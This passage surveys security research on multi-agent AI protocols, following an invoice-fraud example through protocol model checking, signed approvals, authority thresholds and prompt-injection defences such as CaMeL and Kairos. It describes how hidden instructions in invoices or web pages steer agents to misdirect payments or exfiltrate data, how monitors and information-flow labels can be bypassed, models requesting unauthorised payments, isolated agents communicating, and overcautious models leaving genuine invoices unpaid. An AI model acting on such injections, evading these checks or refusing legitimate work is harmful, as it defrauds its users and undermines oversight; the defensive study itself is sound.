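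Whether each of the 33 violations breaches the standard depends on the source of the condition, which Zheng and Zhang label. If the condition comes from a "must" in the specification, violating it breaches the standard. If it comes from a "should", the violation only departs from a recommendation. If the specification doesn't contain the requirement, the researchers added it themselves, and a violation shows at most that the protocol could be stricter.

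*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which extended the work in June, reports 35 findings in the 55 combinations, along with ten passes and ten that did not apply. A2A failed six checks. The paper reproduces four of these failures in A2A's published software: unlimited delegation, no consent step, no audit record and no revocation of credentials. A2A does not require any of these controls, so the four findings are design gaps rather than breaches of the specification.

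The breach is clearer in MCP, which requires servers to sanitise tool output. Zheng and colleagues sent five texts with hidden instructions through the official software library, and all five came out unchanged. MCP's reference servers for web pages, databases and code repositories also let through every pattern the researchers tried. However, it is hard to see how a programmer could fully comply, and a requirement gives no guarantee if software cannot decide whether it has been met. For example, "Pay to the account ending in 8832" can be an attack in one invoice and an ordinary payment detail in another.

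The studies also appear to conflict because they define attestation differently. Zheng and colleagues, who pass A2A on "capability attestation", check whether a declaration is tied to the agent that made it, which a signed card can achieve. Lotfi and colleagues, who list unattested skills as a weakness, want evidence that the declaration is true.

The choice of documents can matter even more. In March, Zheng and Zhang described ANP as a white paper called the Agent Negotiation Protocol and as the least mature of the five, and faulted its message format and session rules. In June, Zheng and colleagues analysed ANP as the Agent Network Protocol, passed it on both points and rated its built-in security mechanisms the strongest in the study. Any citation of these counts therefore needs to name the text and version.

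### Delegation monotonicity and the limits of a bounded check

One of the eleven conditions, delegation monotonicity, requires that authority never grow as agents pass it on. Zheng and Zhang write it as

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A],

which means that everything agent A delegates to agent B must be among A's own original capabilities. Suppose the buyer's agent may read invoices and delivery records but may not make payments. It can then give the accounting agent permission to read both, or only one of them, but never permission to pay. A2A has no rule about the scope of delegation, and the model checker found a sequence of steps in which an agent passes on more than it was entitled to.

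Taken literally, the formula is too strict for ordinary subcontracting. Access to the buyer's records is not one of the accounting agent's original capabilities, so the agent could not give a subcontractor that access even with the buyer's consent. A more practical rule would let each agent pass on only what it has received and has permission to share. If every agent in a chain follows that rule, the last one can't have more authority over the buyer's records than the buyer's agent gave the first. This follows by induction on the length of the chain.

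The model checks were bounded. The March models contained two or three agents and two capabilities, and the June checks also limited each run to twelve operations. These limits do not cast doubt on the violations found, but a pass does not rule out violations with a fourth agent or a thirteenth operation.

Larger models would not close two further gaps. The checker tests only the invariants that someone has written down, and it tests them on a model that people built, with machine help, from ambiguous prose. Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that their own modelling can produce a violation, and they have a separate category for such cases. They also withheld the full sequences of steps until the affected developers had time to respond, which made the March results hard for outsiders to check.

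### Why protocols can fail in combination

A guarantee about one protocol depends on assumptions about everything outside it, and those assumptions can become false when a second protocol supplies its inputs or gives agents another way to act.

Suppose one protocol requires the user's consent before any payment made through it, and another has no consent step. An agent connected to both can pay through the second without consent, and the first protocol's rule still holds. This is a failure of complete mediation, because the agent can bypass the check.

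Zheng and colleagues also describe a less obvious failure involving a bridge, their term for software that connects MCP and A2A. An MCP tool returns a document with a hidden instruction, and the bridge passes the text to the process that coordinates A2A agents. An agent then receives more authority than it was originally granted. Neither protocol's audit record shows the whole sequence, because the bridge is not part of either protocol.

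A similar failure can occur with MCP alone. In a case from the security company Snyk, an agent used one MCP server to fetch a web page and another to convert files. Instructions hidden in the page led the agent to read a local file with the second server and send the contents out through the first, even though both servers worked as designed.

To study such cases, researchers combined the models of two protocols, added the bridge's actions and wrote invariants for the combined system. In March, Zheng and Zhang tested 21 such invariants in five combined models and found 20 violated; the other held by construction. In a June study, 30 of 43 requirements failed in eight combined models, including seven of nine for MCP with A2A. The June study shares two authors and most of its method with the March study, so it extends the earlier result but doesn't confirm it independently.

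Zheng and Zhang stress that an analysis of single protocols would have missed all 20 of the March violations. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can test an invariant about a bridge in a model without one. In the MCP–A2A case, each protocol had also already failed a relevant check on its own. MCP let hidden instructions through, and A2A set no limit on delegation. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether two sound protocols become unsound when combined.

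Zheng and colleagues examined 35 security responsibilities across four protocols and looked for an owner and a working mechanism for each. Apart from basic checks on message format and sessions, they found that only ANP's identity check had both. No protocol made anyone responsible for what happens between protocols.

### Amending the specifications or redesigning the system

Researchers disagree about how to close these gaps. Lotfi and colleagues would amend A2A with rules on ownership, provenance and attestation. Zheng and colleagues would also write contracts for bridges, stating what each one may read, forward or do. Yao and colleagues consider such additions insufficient. They argue that designers must build trust into an agent network from the start, so that no sequence of actions can reach an unsafe state.

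The objection to "bolted-on" checks rests on a formal distinction. Let δ(s, a) be the state that follows when an agent takes action a in state s. In a bolted-on design, δ can produce unsafe states, which a monitor has to reject. In a "baked-in" design, δ(s, a) is safe for every safe state s and every action a.

A perfect monitor with complete mediation, however, gives the combined system a transition function of its own:

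δ*(s, a) = δ(s, a) if that state is safe, and s otherwise.

This satisfies the baked-in definition, just as the payment gate does. In practice, a baked-in design also acts as a gate. Yao and colleagues leave unsafe actions undefined in such a design, but an agent can still request one, and the software must then refuse it.

The distinction therefore separates good enforcement from bad rather than one architecture from another. Yao and colleagues expect monitors to more than double response times and give inconsistent verdicts, and baked-in rules to be fast and consistent, but they did not measure either. Their description of monitors fits a language model that judges other models. The payment gate is also a monitor, but it compares an invoice, an amount and an account, so it would be fast and consistent.

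Much more depends on whether software can decide what "unsafe" means. Software can decide whether a payment matches an approval, but it cannot decide from its own records whether a supplier is a fraud or whether the goods in a crate match the delivery note. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks for the "best" route, meaning one that avoids danger, and a receiving agent that chooses the shortest. They would require the receiver's action to be consistent with the sender's intent, but some part of the system still has to judge whether it is. They also suggest validating each change of state against formal conditions, which is again the work of a monitor. They concede that reasoning about intent could slow the system and that rigid rules could limit what agents can do.

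Giving agents fewer ways to express a harmful action, as the baked-in approach does, is still useful. Yao and colleagues contrast a filter that looks for social security numbers in an agent's output with a system that has no such field to query. The buyer could similarly build a payment tool that accepts a supplier number instead of a bank account. The tool would look up the account in the buyer's own register, so small print on an invoice could no longer redirect the money. An attacker would have to get the register changed, so changes to it would need a gate too.

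Software can address two of the three A2A weaknesses. A server can enforce ownership of a context by comparing two identifiers, and software can check a signed record of who delegated to whom. Whether designers add checks later or plan for them from the beginning, the third weakness remains, because no program can tell from an Agent Card whether the agent it describes is good at detecting fraud.

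### Alternatives to self-declared skills

For claims of this kind, the buyer needs evidence from elsewhere. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six grounds on which one agent can rely on another. Applied to the accounting agent, they look like this:

| Ground | What the buyer relies on | Main assumption | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The skills listed on the Agent Card | The firm is honest and competent | Anyone can list any skill |
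| Brief | A certificate from an auditor | The auditor is careful and withdraws outdated certificates | The agent can get worse after certification |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of which program ran or what it computed | The task has a checkable definition | A program can run exactly as written and still be bad at the job |
| Stake | A deposit that the firm loses if it cheats | Someone can establish the fault | Cheating can bring in more than the deposit |
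| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | Ratings are honest and identities last | A firm can behave well until a large invoice arrives |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can read and do | The limits have no way around them | Tight limits make the agent less useful |

Hu and Rong classify A2A as relying mainly on claim and constraint, with certificates and access tokens providing some briefs. They consider this combination adequate for companies that already know their partners and can restrict access to a fixed list. It is much weaker in an open market, where a dishonest operator can publish a new card under a new name after every fraud.

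Their comparison is conceptual and includes no experiments, but the numbers from the invoice example illustrate the limits in the table. A $50,000 deposit might deter a firm from helping to steal $10,000, provided that someone can prove what it did, but it would not deter the firm from helping with a false invoice for $480,000. A record of 200 honest checks on small invoices would not prove the firm trustworthy either, since a patient fraudster would build up the same record.

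Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is sufficient and recommend stronger combinations as the possible harm grows. Claims and certificates might be enough for reading public data, while a large payment would require proof, a substantial deposit and strict limits on access. They favour starting with no trust and adding only the assumptions a task needs.

Constraint depends less on the accounting agent's character than the other five grounds do. The buyer could remove bank details from the invoices it sends the agent and give it no access to the payment tool, so a false claim of skill would not directly expose the buyer's bank account. The agent could still clear an invoice without checking it reliably, and an approver who relied on that result might authorize payment for goods that never arrived.

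## Authenticated messages and signed approvals

The payment gate described earlier relies on the rule that only the approver can add an approval to the issued list. On a single machine, ordinary access control can enforce that rule. When an approval arrives over a network, perhaps through other companies' agents, the gate needs another way to check that the approver wrote it and that nobody has altered it. Digital signatures, used with hash functions, provide this check.

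### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. If someone changes "account ending in 1107" to "account ending in 8832" in an invoice, the digest changes. A good hash function also has second-preimage resistance, which means that, given one message, nobody can feasibly find a different message with the same digest. But anyone can compute a digest, so it doesn't show who wrote the message, and an attacker who alters the invoice can attach a new digest.

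A signature adds a secret. Under the United States standard, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signatory has a private key, which must stay secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. For the invoice, signing works like this:

1. The approver's software writes the approval as a string of bytes that names the invoice, the amount of $10,000 and the account ending in 1107. It then computes the digest.
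2. It uses the digest and the approver's private key to produce the signature.
3. The gate computes the digest of the bytes it received and checks the signature with the approver's public key.

The check fails if anyone has changed the account on the way. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. A third party can repeat the check, so the buyer could also use the signature as evidence against an approver who later denied signing.

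Both assurances depend on who controls the key. A thief who copies the approver's private key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the approver's own. The gate must also hold the right public key, since an attacker who registers a key under the approver's name can sign as the approver. NIST warns that following its standard doesn't guarantee that an implementation, or the system that uses it, is secure.

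Verifying a signature does not check whether the message is true or whether the signer has the right to approve payments. An approver can sign "the goods have arrived" when the warehouse is empty, and the signature will be valid. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish authentication, which verifies someone's identity, from authorisation, which grants them access. A supplier's signature on its own invoice authenticates the supplier, and a signature on an Agent Card authenticates the card's publisher, but neither signature authorises a payment. A signature also remains valid if somebody sends the same approval again, so the gate still needs its list of used approvals.

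### Sending one message by five routes

Encryption in transit doesn't always protect a message between agents. If the supplier's agent and the buyer's agent communicate through a broker, each may have an encrypted connection to the broker, but the broker can still read and change their messages. A signature by the sender would expose any change. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative for companies that don't want to issue, store and replace private keys across many independently run agents.

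The sender fixes the exact bytes of a message and uses k = 2t + 1 routes, which are separate delivery channels such as different brokers or network providers. To save bandwidth, t + 1 routes carry the full message with its digest, and the other t carry only the digest. The receiver accepts a digest if more than k/2 routes deliver it, then takes the message from any route whose full message matches that digest. A route that doesn't deliver in time still counts in k, so an attacker cannot lower the required number by blocking routes.

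The theorem has four assumptions:

- honest routes deliver identical bytes and digests;
- the hash function has second-preimage resistance;
- the sender and the receiver are honest;
- an attacker controls fewer than half of the routes.

If all four conditions hold, the receiver accepts an altered message only with negligible probability, and whenever a digest reaches a majority, the receiver can recover the original.

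For k = 5, three routes carry the full invoice, two carry only the digest, and three matching digests form a majority. If two routes are hostile, the other three still deliver the genuine digest, so it has a majority and a forged digest gets at most two votes. The attacker could attach the genuine digest to a forged invoice, but the receiver recomputes the digest from the invoice, and second-preimage resistance prevents the two from matching. At least one of the three full routes is honest, so the genuine invoice also arrives.

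The proof fails if three routes are hostile. They can all report the digest of the same forged invoice and outvote the two honest routes. Since only two routes carry digests alone, at least one hostile route carries the full text and can deliver the forged invoice, which the receiver will accept.

Ordinary breakdowns use up the same margin. The table assumes that all hostile routes report the same forged digest.

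| Hostile routes | Broken routes | Genuine digests | Forged digests | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Accepts the genuine invoice |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Accepts the genuine invoice |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Rejects the message |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Accepts the forged invoice |

Lun and colleagues describe integrity and availability as failing at the same threshold, which is true when every honest route delivers. With two hostile routes and one broken one, the guarantee against forgery still holds, but the invoice doesn't get through. They acknowledge that anyone choosing k must allow for both attacks and breakdowns.

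The number of routes can overstate the protection they give, because routes may share a provider. If all five run through one company, one break-in there defeats the scheme. If three companies carry two, two and one, the scheme survives a break-in at any one of them but fails if any two are compromised. The buyer can check this division when setting up the system if it knows who actually operates each route, but two providers might rent the same underlying network without telling their customers.

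For the invoice, the most important assumption is that both endpoints are honest, because the scheme protects the message only from when the sender finishes writing it until the receiver accepts it. If the supplier's agent writes a false account number, because its owner is a fraud or a prompt injection has misled it, all five routes deliver the same false number. The scheme also fails if the receiving agent ignores the result of the vote.

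### How MIRROR performed

The experiments used three frameworks for building multi-agent systems (AutoGen, CAMEL and MetaGPT) and standard sets of exam questions and programming tasks. An attacking model rewrote messages in transit to change the answer to a multiple-choice question or insert an unwanted function into a program. Without protection, the attack succeeded on every programming task in AutoGen. In CAMEL, its success rate on the exam questions ranged from 1.4% to 89.8%, depending on how the agents were connected. With five routes, the attack never succeeded when one or two of them were hostile, but in a test on one of the programming sets it always succeeded once three routes were hostile.

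Lun and colleagues describe this jump as what the theorem predicts rather than a discovery. It is good evidence that they implemented the vote correctly, but not evidence about independent routes, since all five routes were parallel requests to the same backend, simulated within one process. By their own rule about shared providers, a real attacker who compromised that backend would have defeated every run.

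The researchers also tried a language model as a judge of suspicious messages. It stopped most attacks, but it blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs in some configurations and used 35 times as many tokens in the MetaGPT test. MIRROR needs no extra language model calls, but sending several copies takes bandwidth and time. The study didn't measure the delay.

Signatures give a stronger guarantee, as Lun and colleagues accept. A receiver with the sender's public key can detect a change on a single route, without relying on a majority. Even if all five routes were hostile, they could block a signed invoice but could not alter it unnoticed. MIRROR's digests involve no secret, so the buyer could not use them to prove to an outsider who sent the invoice. For a buyer with a few approvers, these advantages seem well worth the work of managing a few keys. The case for MIRROR is stronger among many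 loosely connected agents whose owners share no system of keys.

### Delivering, signing and paying

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system with separate structures for communication, authorisation and execution. It separates them because a message can arrive intact from an agent that had no authority to approve a payment, and an approved payment may never be made.

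The communication graph records which agents can send messages to which others. The authorisation structure lists, for each protected action, the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough. The execution graph records which agents can request the action and whether the tool checks the approvals first. In the invoice example, the accounting firm's agent may be able to forward an approval but not sign one, and the buyer's agent may be able to request a payment but not approve it.

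When the buyer's agent requests the payment, it submits a set of signed statements as proof. The gate in front of the payment tool then checks that the statements refer to this exact claim and action, that they are recent enough, and that their signers include at least one sufficient group. Two signatures from the same approver count as one.

The authority cut is the size of the smallest sufficient group:

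κ(x) = the minimum of |Q| over all groups Q that can authorise action x.

If approver A alone can authorise the $10,000 payment, the only minimal group is {A} and the authority cut is 1. If any two of A, B and C can authorise it, the minimal groups are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, and the authority cut is 2.

The cut limits what an attacker can do with stolen or corrupted signers. Every valid proof needs signatures from a sufficient group, which has at least κ different members. If fewer than κ signers are compromised, at least one honest signer must have signed. No valid proof of a false claim can then exist, provided that honest signers never sign unsupported false claims and nobody can forge a signature or use another signer's key. Under a two-of-three rule, an attacker who controls only B cannot obtain a valid approval for the false account.

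The cut is a number of people or keys, not a probability, and rules with the same cut can differ a lot in practice. Suppose each approver mistakenly signs 5% of false claims, independently of the others. The last rule below adds an emergency override by a finance director, D, who has the same error rate.

| Rule | Authority cut | Chance that a false claim gets a valid approval | Can the buyer pay if A is absent? |
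|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 5% | No |
| Both A and B | 2 | 0.25% | No |
| Any two of A, B and C | 2 | about 0.7% | Yes |
| Any two of A, B and C, or D alone | 1 | about 5.7% | Yes |

Under a two-of-three rule, any of three pairs of signers can approve a false claim, while a rule that requires both A and B allows only one pair. But two-of-three can still work when one approver is on holiday. The override brings the cut back to 1, however carefully the buyer chose the other three approvers.

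### When models request payments they cannot make

Zhu and colleagues tested the separation on synthetic tasks, such as reimbursing an expense. The agent saw a claim that someone had approved the expense but could not see the official record, which might not match the claim. It could request the payment, take a safe step such as seeking confirmation, or do nothing.

One experiment tested four models on 48 tasks. In the trials where the claim was false and the proof invalid, Nemotron 3 Super 120B requested the protected action 52.1% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 54.2%, GPT-5.4 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 never. The gate rejected every such request, so no payment took place.

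No unauthorised payments went through because a deterministic gate checked every request and the agents had no other way to pay. The rates at which the agents requested such payments are more informative, because they indicate what would happen without the gate. A buyer who tested only the complete system would find all four agents equally safe, although two of them tried to make an unauthorised payment in more than half of the trials. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the official record, and it chose a safe step every time.

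*NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into gates, and reports a similar outcome from its tests. Agents issued 122 calls carrying an attacker's details under standard attacks and 61 under adaptive ones, and none went through.

The gate gives no such protection when enough signers are compromised. In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, on 80 tasks, false claims never led to the protected action when the number of compromised signers was below the authority cut, but always did when it reached the cut. The gate worked correctly in both cases, since it was only meant to check the proof, and the proof was valid.

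The behavioural part of this result comes from Llama alone. Claude and Nemotron gave well-formed answers in the pilot but failed checks on their behaviour, and these checks could exclude a model for being cautious. The 100% figure therefore doesn't show that agents in general will act on a valid proof of a false claim. The gate will accept such a proof because its rules say so, which needs no experiment to establish. The low rate below the cut also doesn't show that Llama is careful, because it often requested payments with invalid proofs in the other test.

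Signed credentials can also make a model more willing to act without making it better informed. In a smaller study of 24 tasks, adding an authenticated delegation of authority made Claude and Nemotron request the action more often when the claim was false, by 33 to 42 percentage points, and by similar amounts when it was true. Both versions of a task looked the same to the models, so they had no way to tell which claims were true. In a later test, the models saw only the source's identity, without delegated authority, and their requests showed no general increase. Nemotron's requests on false claims fell from 50% to zero.

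Caution can also prevent legitimate actions. In one study with a two-of-three rule, Claude requested the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true, so an agent that handled invoices this way would pay no false ones but would also leave almost all genuine ones unpaid.

### Signing a description of the wrong payment

The authority cut assumes that honest approvers don't sign false claims, but an approver who sees only the agent's summary may be unable to tell whether a claim is false. For example, the screen might show a $10,000 payment to the usual supplier while the actual tool call pays the account ending in 8832 instead. If the approver's device signs the tool call, the signature is valid even though the approver never knowingly approved that payment.

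European rules for remote payments already require that the authentication code depend on the amount and the payee, and that the payer see both. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to every kind of agent action. In this design, a gateway that the agent cannot reach turns the proposed tool call into a standard record and computes its digest. The gateway displays the record on the approver's phone, the phone signs a value that includes the digest, and the gateway carries out only the stored record. The agent may add an explanation, but the screen labels it as untrusted. *AID-Guard* (2026) similarly requires that, before the user signs, a trusted screen show every field that grants authority.

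To measure the effect of the display, Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models from nine companies to act as approvers. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the gateway's record. In one case, the user wanted to email a report to a manager, and the agent added a hidden recipient that its description left out. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the record.

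The better display also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests. In most of these refusals, the models objected to the researchers' placeholders for real reports. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The study included no human approvers, so it doesn't show how often people would notice the same discrepancies.

These results mean that a buyer cannot rely on more signatures to solve the problem. Approvers who all see the same misleading summary can all sign the same false payment, whatever the authority cut is. Using different models would not help much if the summary leaves out the fact they need.

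Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols for an unlimited number of sessions, to verify that their design executes an action only if the approver approved exactly that action. The proof assumes that the approver decides from the trusted fields, that only the device's owner can register the first key, and that the page shows the same action it sends for signing. When they removed the first assumption, Tamarin found an attack in which the agent's explanation describes a payment of 5 to Alice, but the action pays 500 to an attacker. The approver believes the explanation and signs. The theorem about the signature still holds, because the device did sign the payment of 500.

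Deployed systems often bind approvals less tightly. In the same study's audit, the researchers could measure the binding of eight approval mechanisms, and four of them allowed someone to change the action after approval. From reading the interfaces of the ten runtimes, the researchers concluded that none produced a record that an outsider could verify. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a Google design for purchases by agents, did better. It rejected all of the researchers' attempts to change a payment, and it matches payees by a fixed identifier. But its sample approval screen shows a name that the merchant chooses, so two different payees can look the same. This weakness is in the sample screen and does not alter the signed payment order.

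An approval can also become outdated, and its signature stays valid even after the approval is revoked, as in the earlier procurement example. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes checking authority when the action takes effect. It counts 17 published security advisories, from three products, in which an approval did not properly cover what happened. In 12 of them, the action went beyond the approval, though nothing had changed since it was given. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script. Even a check when the action takes effect finds only recorded revocations, so the approval will still look current if the goods are damaged but nobody has opened the crate.

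### When the authority cut overstates the protection

The authority cut is correct only if the signers are as separate as the rule assumes. If one server stores the keys of both A and B, a single break-in can satisfy a two-of-three rule whose cut is 2. Compromising an administrator who can reset any approver's key has the same effect. The buyer should therefore ask how many separate break-ins an attacker would need, much as Lun and colleagues count groups of routes instead of individual routes.

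Signers that run the same model can all fail for the same reason, even if each has its own key. Zhu and colleagues define the signers as independent holders of credentials, who need not correspond one-to-one with agents. That definition is enough for counting stolen keys, but it doesn't cover how likely the signers are to make the same mistake.

A faulty verifier can break the bound even if no signer is compromised. For example, it might count two signatures from A as two approvers, or check the signature on one payment and send a different one to the bank. Other faults stop legitimate payments. Two programs may write the same amount as different bytes and so compute different digests. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes decimal numbers in a way that a verifier in another programming language might not reproduce. Three of the five sample numbers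 would have produced a different digest. The verifier would then refuse a genuine approval, which harms liveness but lets no false payment through.

The gate also checks only the actions that reach it, and the policy lets some actions skip it. When Kodathala and colleagues replayed a set of attacks in which the agent lied about its actions, their display cut the success rate from 54% to 3% for a simulated approver who compared each action with the task. All the remaining successes were actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. Similarly, if only payments above $5,000 need a signature, an agent could split the $10,000 invoice into three smaller payments unless the gate also limits the total.

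Other bypasses are unintended routes, which a map of permitted connections will not show. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A buyer that relies on isolation to keep the accounting agent away from the bank should therefore test the isolation. It should also store the bank credentials only inside the payment tool, so that an agent that finds another connection to the bank still cannot log in.

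## Preventing untrusted text from directing an agent's actions

A signature shows who sent an invoice, but not whether an agent should act on the text inside it. Suppose a buyer's regular supplier signs a genuine invoice whose small print includes an instruction to pay the account ending in 8832. An attacker may have added this line to a template that the supplier's software copies into every bill. The signature is valid, but the buyer's agent receives an instruction that the buyer never gave.

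The payment gate would refuse this transfer because no approval matches it. But the agent has other tools, and the small print could instead contain instructions to email the buyer's price list to a competitor or mark a disputed bill as settled. If a person had to approve every such action, the agent could do little on its own, so designers look for ways to keep the text from determining which actions the agent takes.

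### Resisting instructions or restricting their influence

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to make a model better at ignoring instructions in untrusted text. Developers can train the model to rank its user's instructions above text from elsewhere, filter out suspicious passages before the model reads them, or mark untrusted text so that it stands out. These methods all rely on learned behaviour, so tests can measure how often they work but can't guarantee that they always will. When the researchers tested five models without further protection, hidden instructions succeeded in 36.1% of attempts against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. They warn that this may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, because attackers who adapted their methods have beaten every frontier model in a large public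 competition.

The other approach is information-flow control. Software records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and blocks actions that would use data from a source not trusted for that purpose or send data to someone not allowed to read it. This limits what the model's output can affect, even if an invoice's small print misleads the model. If the software tracks origins correctly and checks every action, it can guarantee that no text in an invoice adds a step to the agent's task.

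### How CaMeL handles the invoice

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), adds software that tracks the data passed between them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains CaMeL's parts in detail. Suppose the buyer types "Pay invoice 417 if it matches the order."

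1. The planning model sees this request and descriptions of the tools, but no invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and account, fetches the order, compares the amounts and pays if they agree.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the invoice in a variable without showing it to the planning model.
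3. The program asks the reading model to extract the amount and the account. This model has no tools and can only return values in the requested form.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Values calculated from other values inherit their labels, so the extracted account keeps the label "from the invoice".
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

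If the small print contains an instruction to email the price list to a competitor, no email is sent, because the program contains no such step and the reading model cannot send email. If the small print names the account ending in 8832, the reading model may return that account, and the program will then try to pay it. Only the policy can prevent this payment, for example by accepting accounts solely from the buyer's own supplier register.

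The protection against added steps is called control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues define it as confining an agent's tool calls to a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs, which they call branch steering. For example, a program that pays whenever the invoice amount matches the order will pay a supplier that invoices for the exact amount but ships nothing. To prevent this, the program would also need to check the delivery record.

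False data can also end up in a field the policy permits. If the plan includes a summary of the invoice for the finance manager, the small print can make that summary false. The email goes to the right person and contains only data she may read, so checking it against the plan and the labels would not stop it.

### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, contains 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents another competing system and reports a rerun of CaMeL on all 97 tasks. The table also includes *Kairos*, which monitors the agent's effects from outside and needs no change to the agent.

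| System | AgentDojo tasks | Completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies, rerun by Garby and colleagues | Banking | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies, rerun by Garby and colleagues | Banking | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | Banking | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, rerun for *SecureClaw* | All | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| *Kairos*, refusing all doubtful actions | AgentDojo | 42.7% | Similar to the row below |
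| *Kairos*, judging doubtful actions later | AgentDojo | 85.1% | 2.7% |

The banking rows all use GPT-5.2, with three runs of each task. Developers of rival systems produced the CaMeL figures using their own adaptations of CaMeL, and some of its banking runs under attack did not finish. Nikolaou and colleagues, whose work extends CaMeL, got a higher figure with Claude Haiku 4.5, with CaMeL completing 49 of the 97 tasks. The drop in completed tasks depends on the model and the set-up, but it is large in all three tests.

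Part of the loss in task success comes from planning in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this part by running CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers first had to document every tool's output format. Stronger models seem to be better at planning without seeing the output.

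The policies also reduce the number of tasks completed, and this loss may not shrink in the same way. With policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs with both GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, which suggests that the policies limited the result more than the model did. Garby and colleagues report a similar drop for TypeGuard, which uses a typed programming language to check an agent's program. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers respond that many of the benchmark's tasks require data flows "that no secure policy would admit".

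The policies also stopped very few attacks in the banking test, because the fixed plan had already stopped most of them. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed a tool call or file read that the user's request would never put into the plan. A buyer still has reason to include the policies, because a fraudster who knows that the buyer pays invoices would target the account number, which the fixed plan doesn't protect.

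### When untrusted text has to decide the next step

The only successful attack against CaMeL with GPT-5.2 occurred on a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, so whoever controlled the untrusted file could call any of them, even though CaMeL executed the plan correctly.

Randori handles such tasks by endorsement, explicitly treating an untrusted value as trusted. The planning model must write each endorsement into the program before outside data can influence it. This allowed several tasks that strict rules made impossible. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and both involved a request to pay according to a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate version of the task failed. If the buyer says "pay whatever account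 the invoice names", labels cannot distinguish a correct account from a false one, because both come from the invoice. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of information-flow control in general, and note that CaMeL's developers place it outside their threat model.

*Kairos* holds back doubtful actions while the agent continues, and later has a language model or a person judge them with more evidence. This brought task success on AgentDojo to about the level of the unprotected agent, 82.7%, and reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The guarantee is narrower than CaMeL's because it covers only confinement, meaning that no effect leaves the agent's environment until the monitor releases it. It does not cover the decision to release, since the language model making it reads untrusted text and can itself be manipulated by an injection.

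Unpredictable tasks are harder to plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen. The resulting plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo plans. On average, a language model's answer determined the path at 24.2 of those branches, so text on the screen has far more opportunities for branch steering. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change while the agent works.

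### Leaks through the program itself

Labels can also miss information that leaks through which branch a program takes. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose the buyer's bank balance is secret. A program sets the variable *rich* to "true" and changes it to "false" if the balance is below a threshold. If the balance is not below the threshold, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never labels *rich* as secret, even though its value now reveals that the balance is at or above the threshold. A later step can test *rich* and send an email to an outsider if it is still "true".

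Retrying also leaks information. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and CaMeL restarts blocked programs from a loop outside the interpreter that tracks the labels. An observer who learns only whether each attempt was blocked gains one bit per attempt, so twenty attempts are enough to identify one of about a million possible balances.

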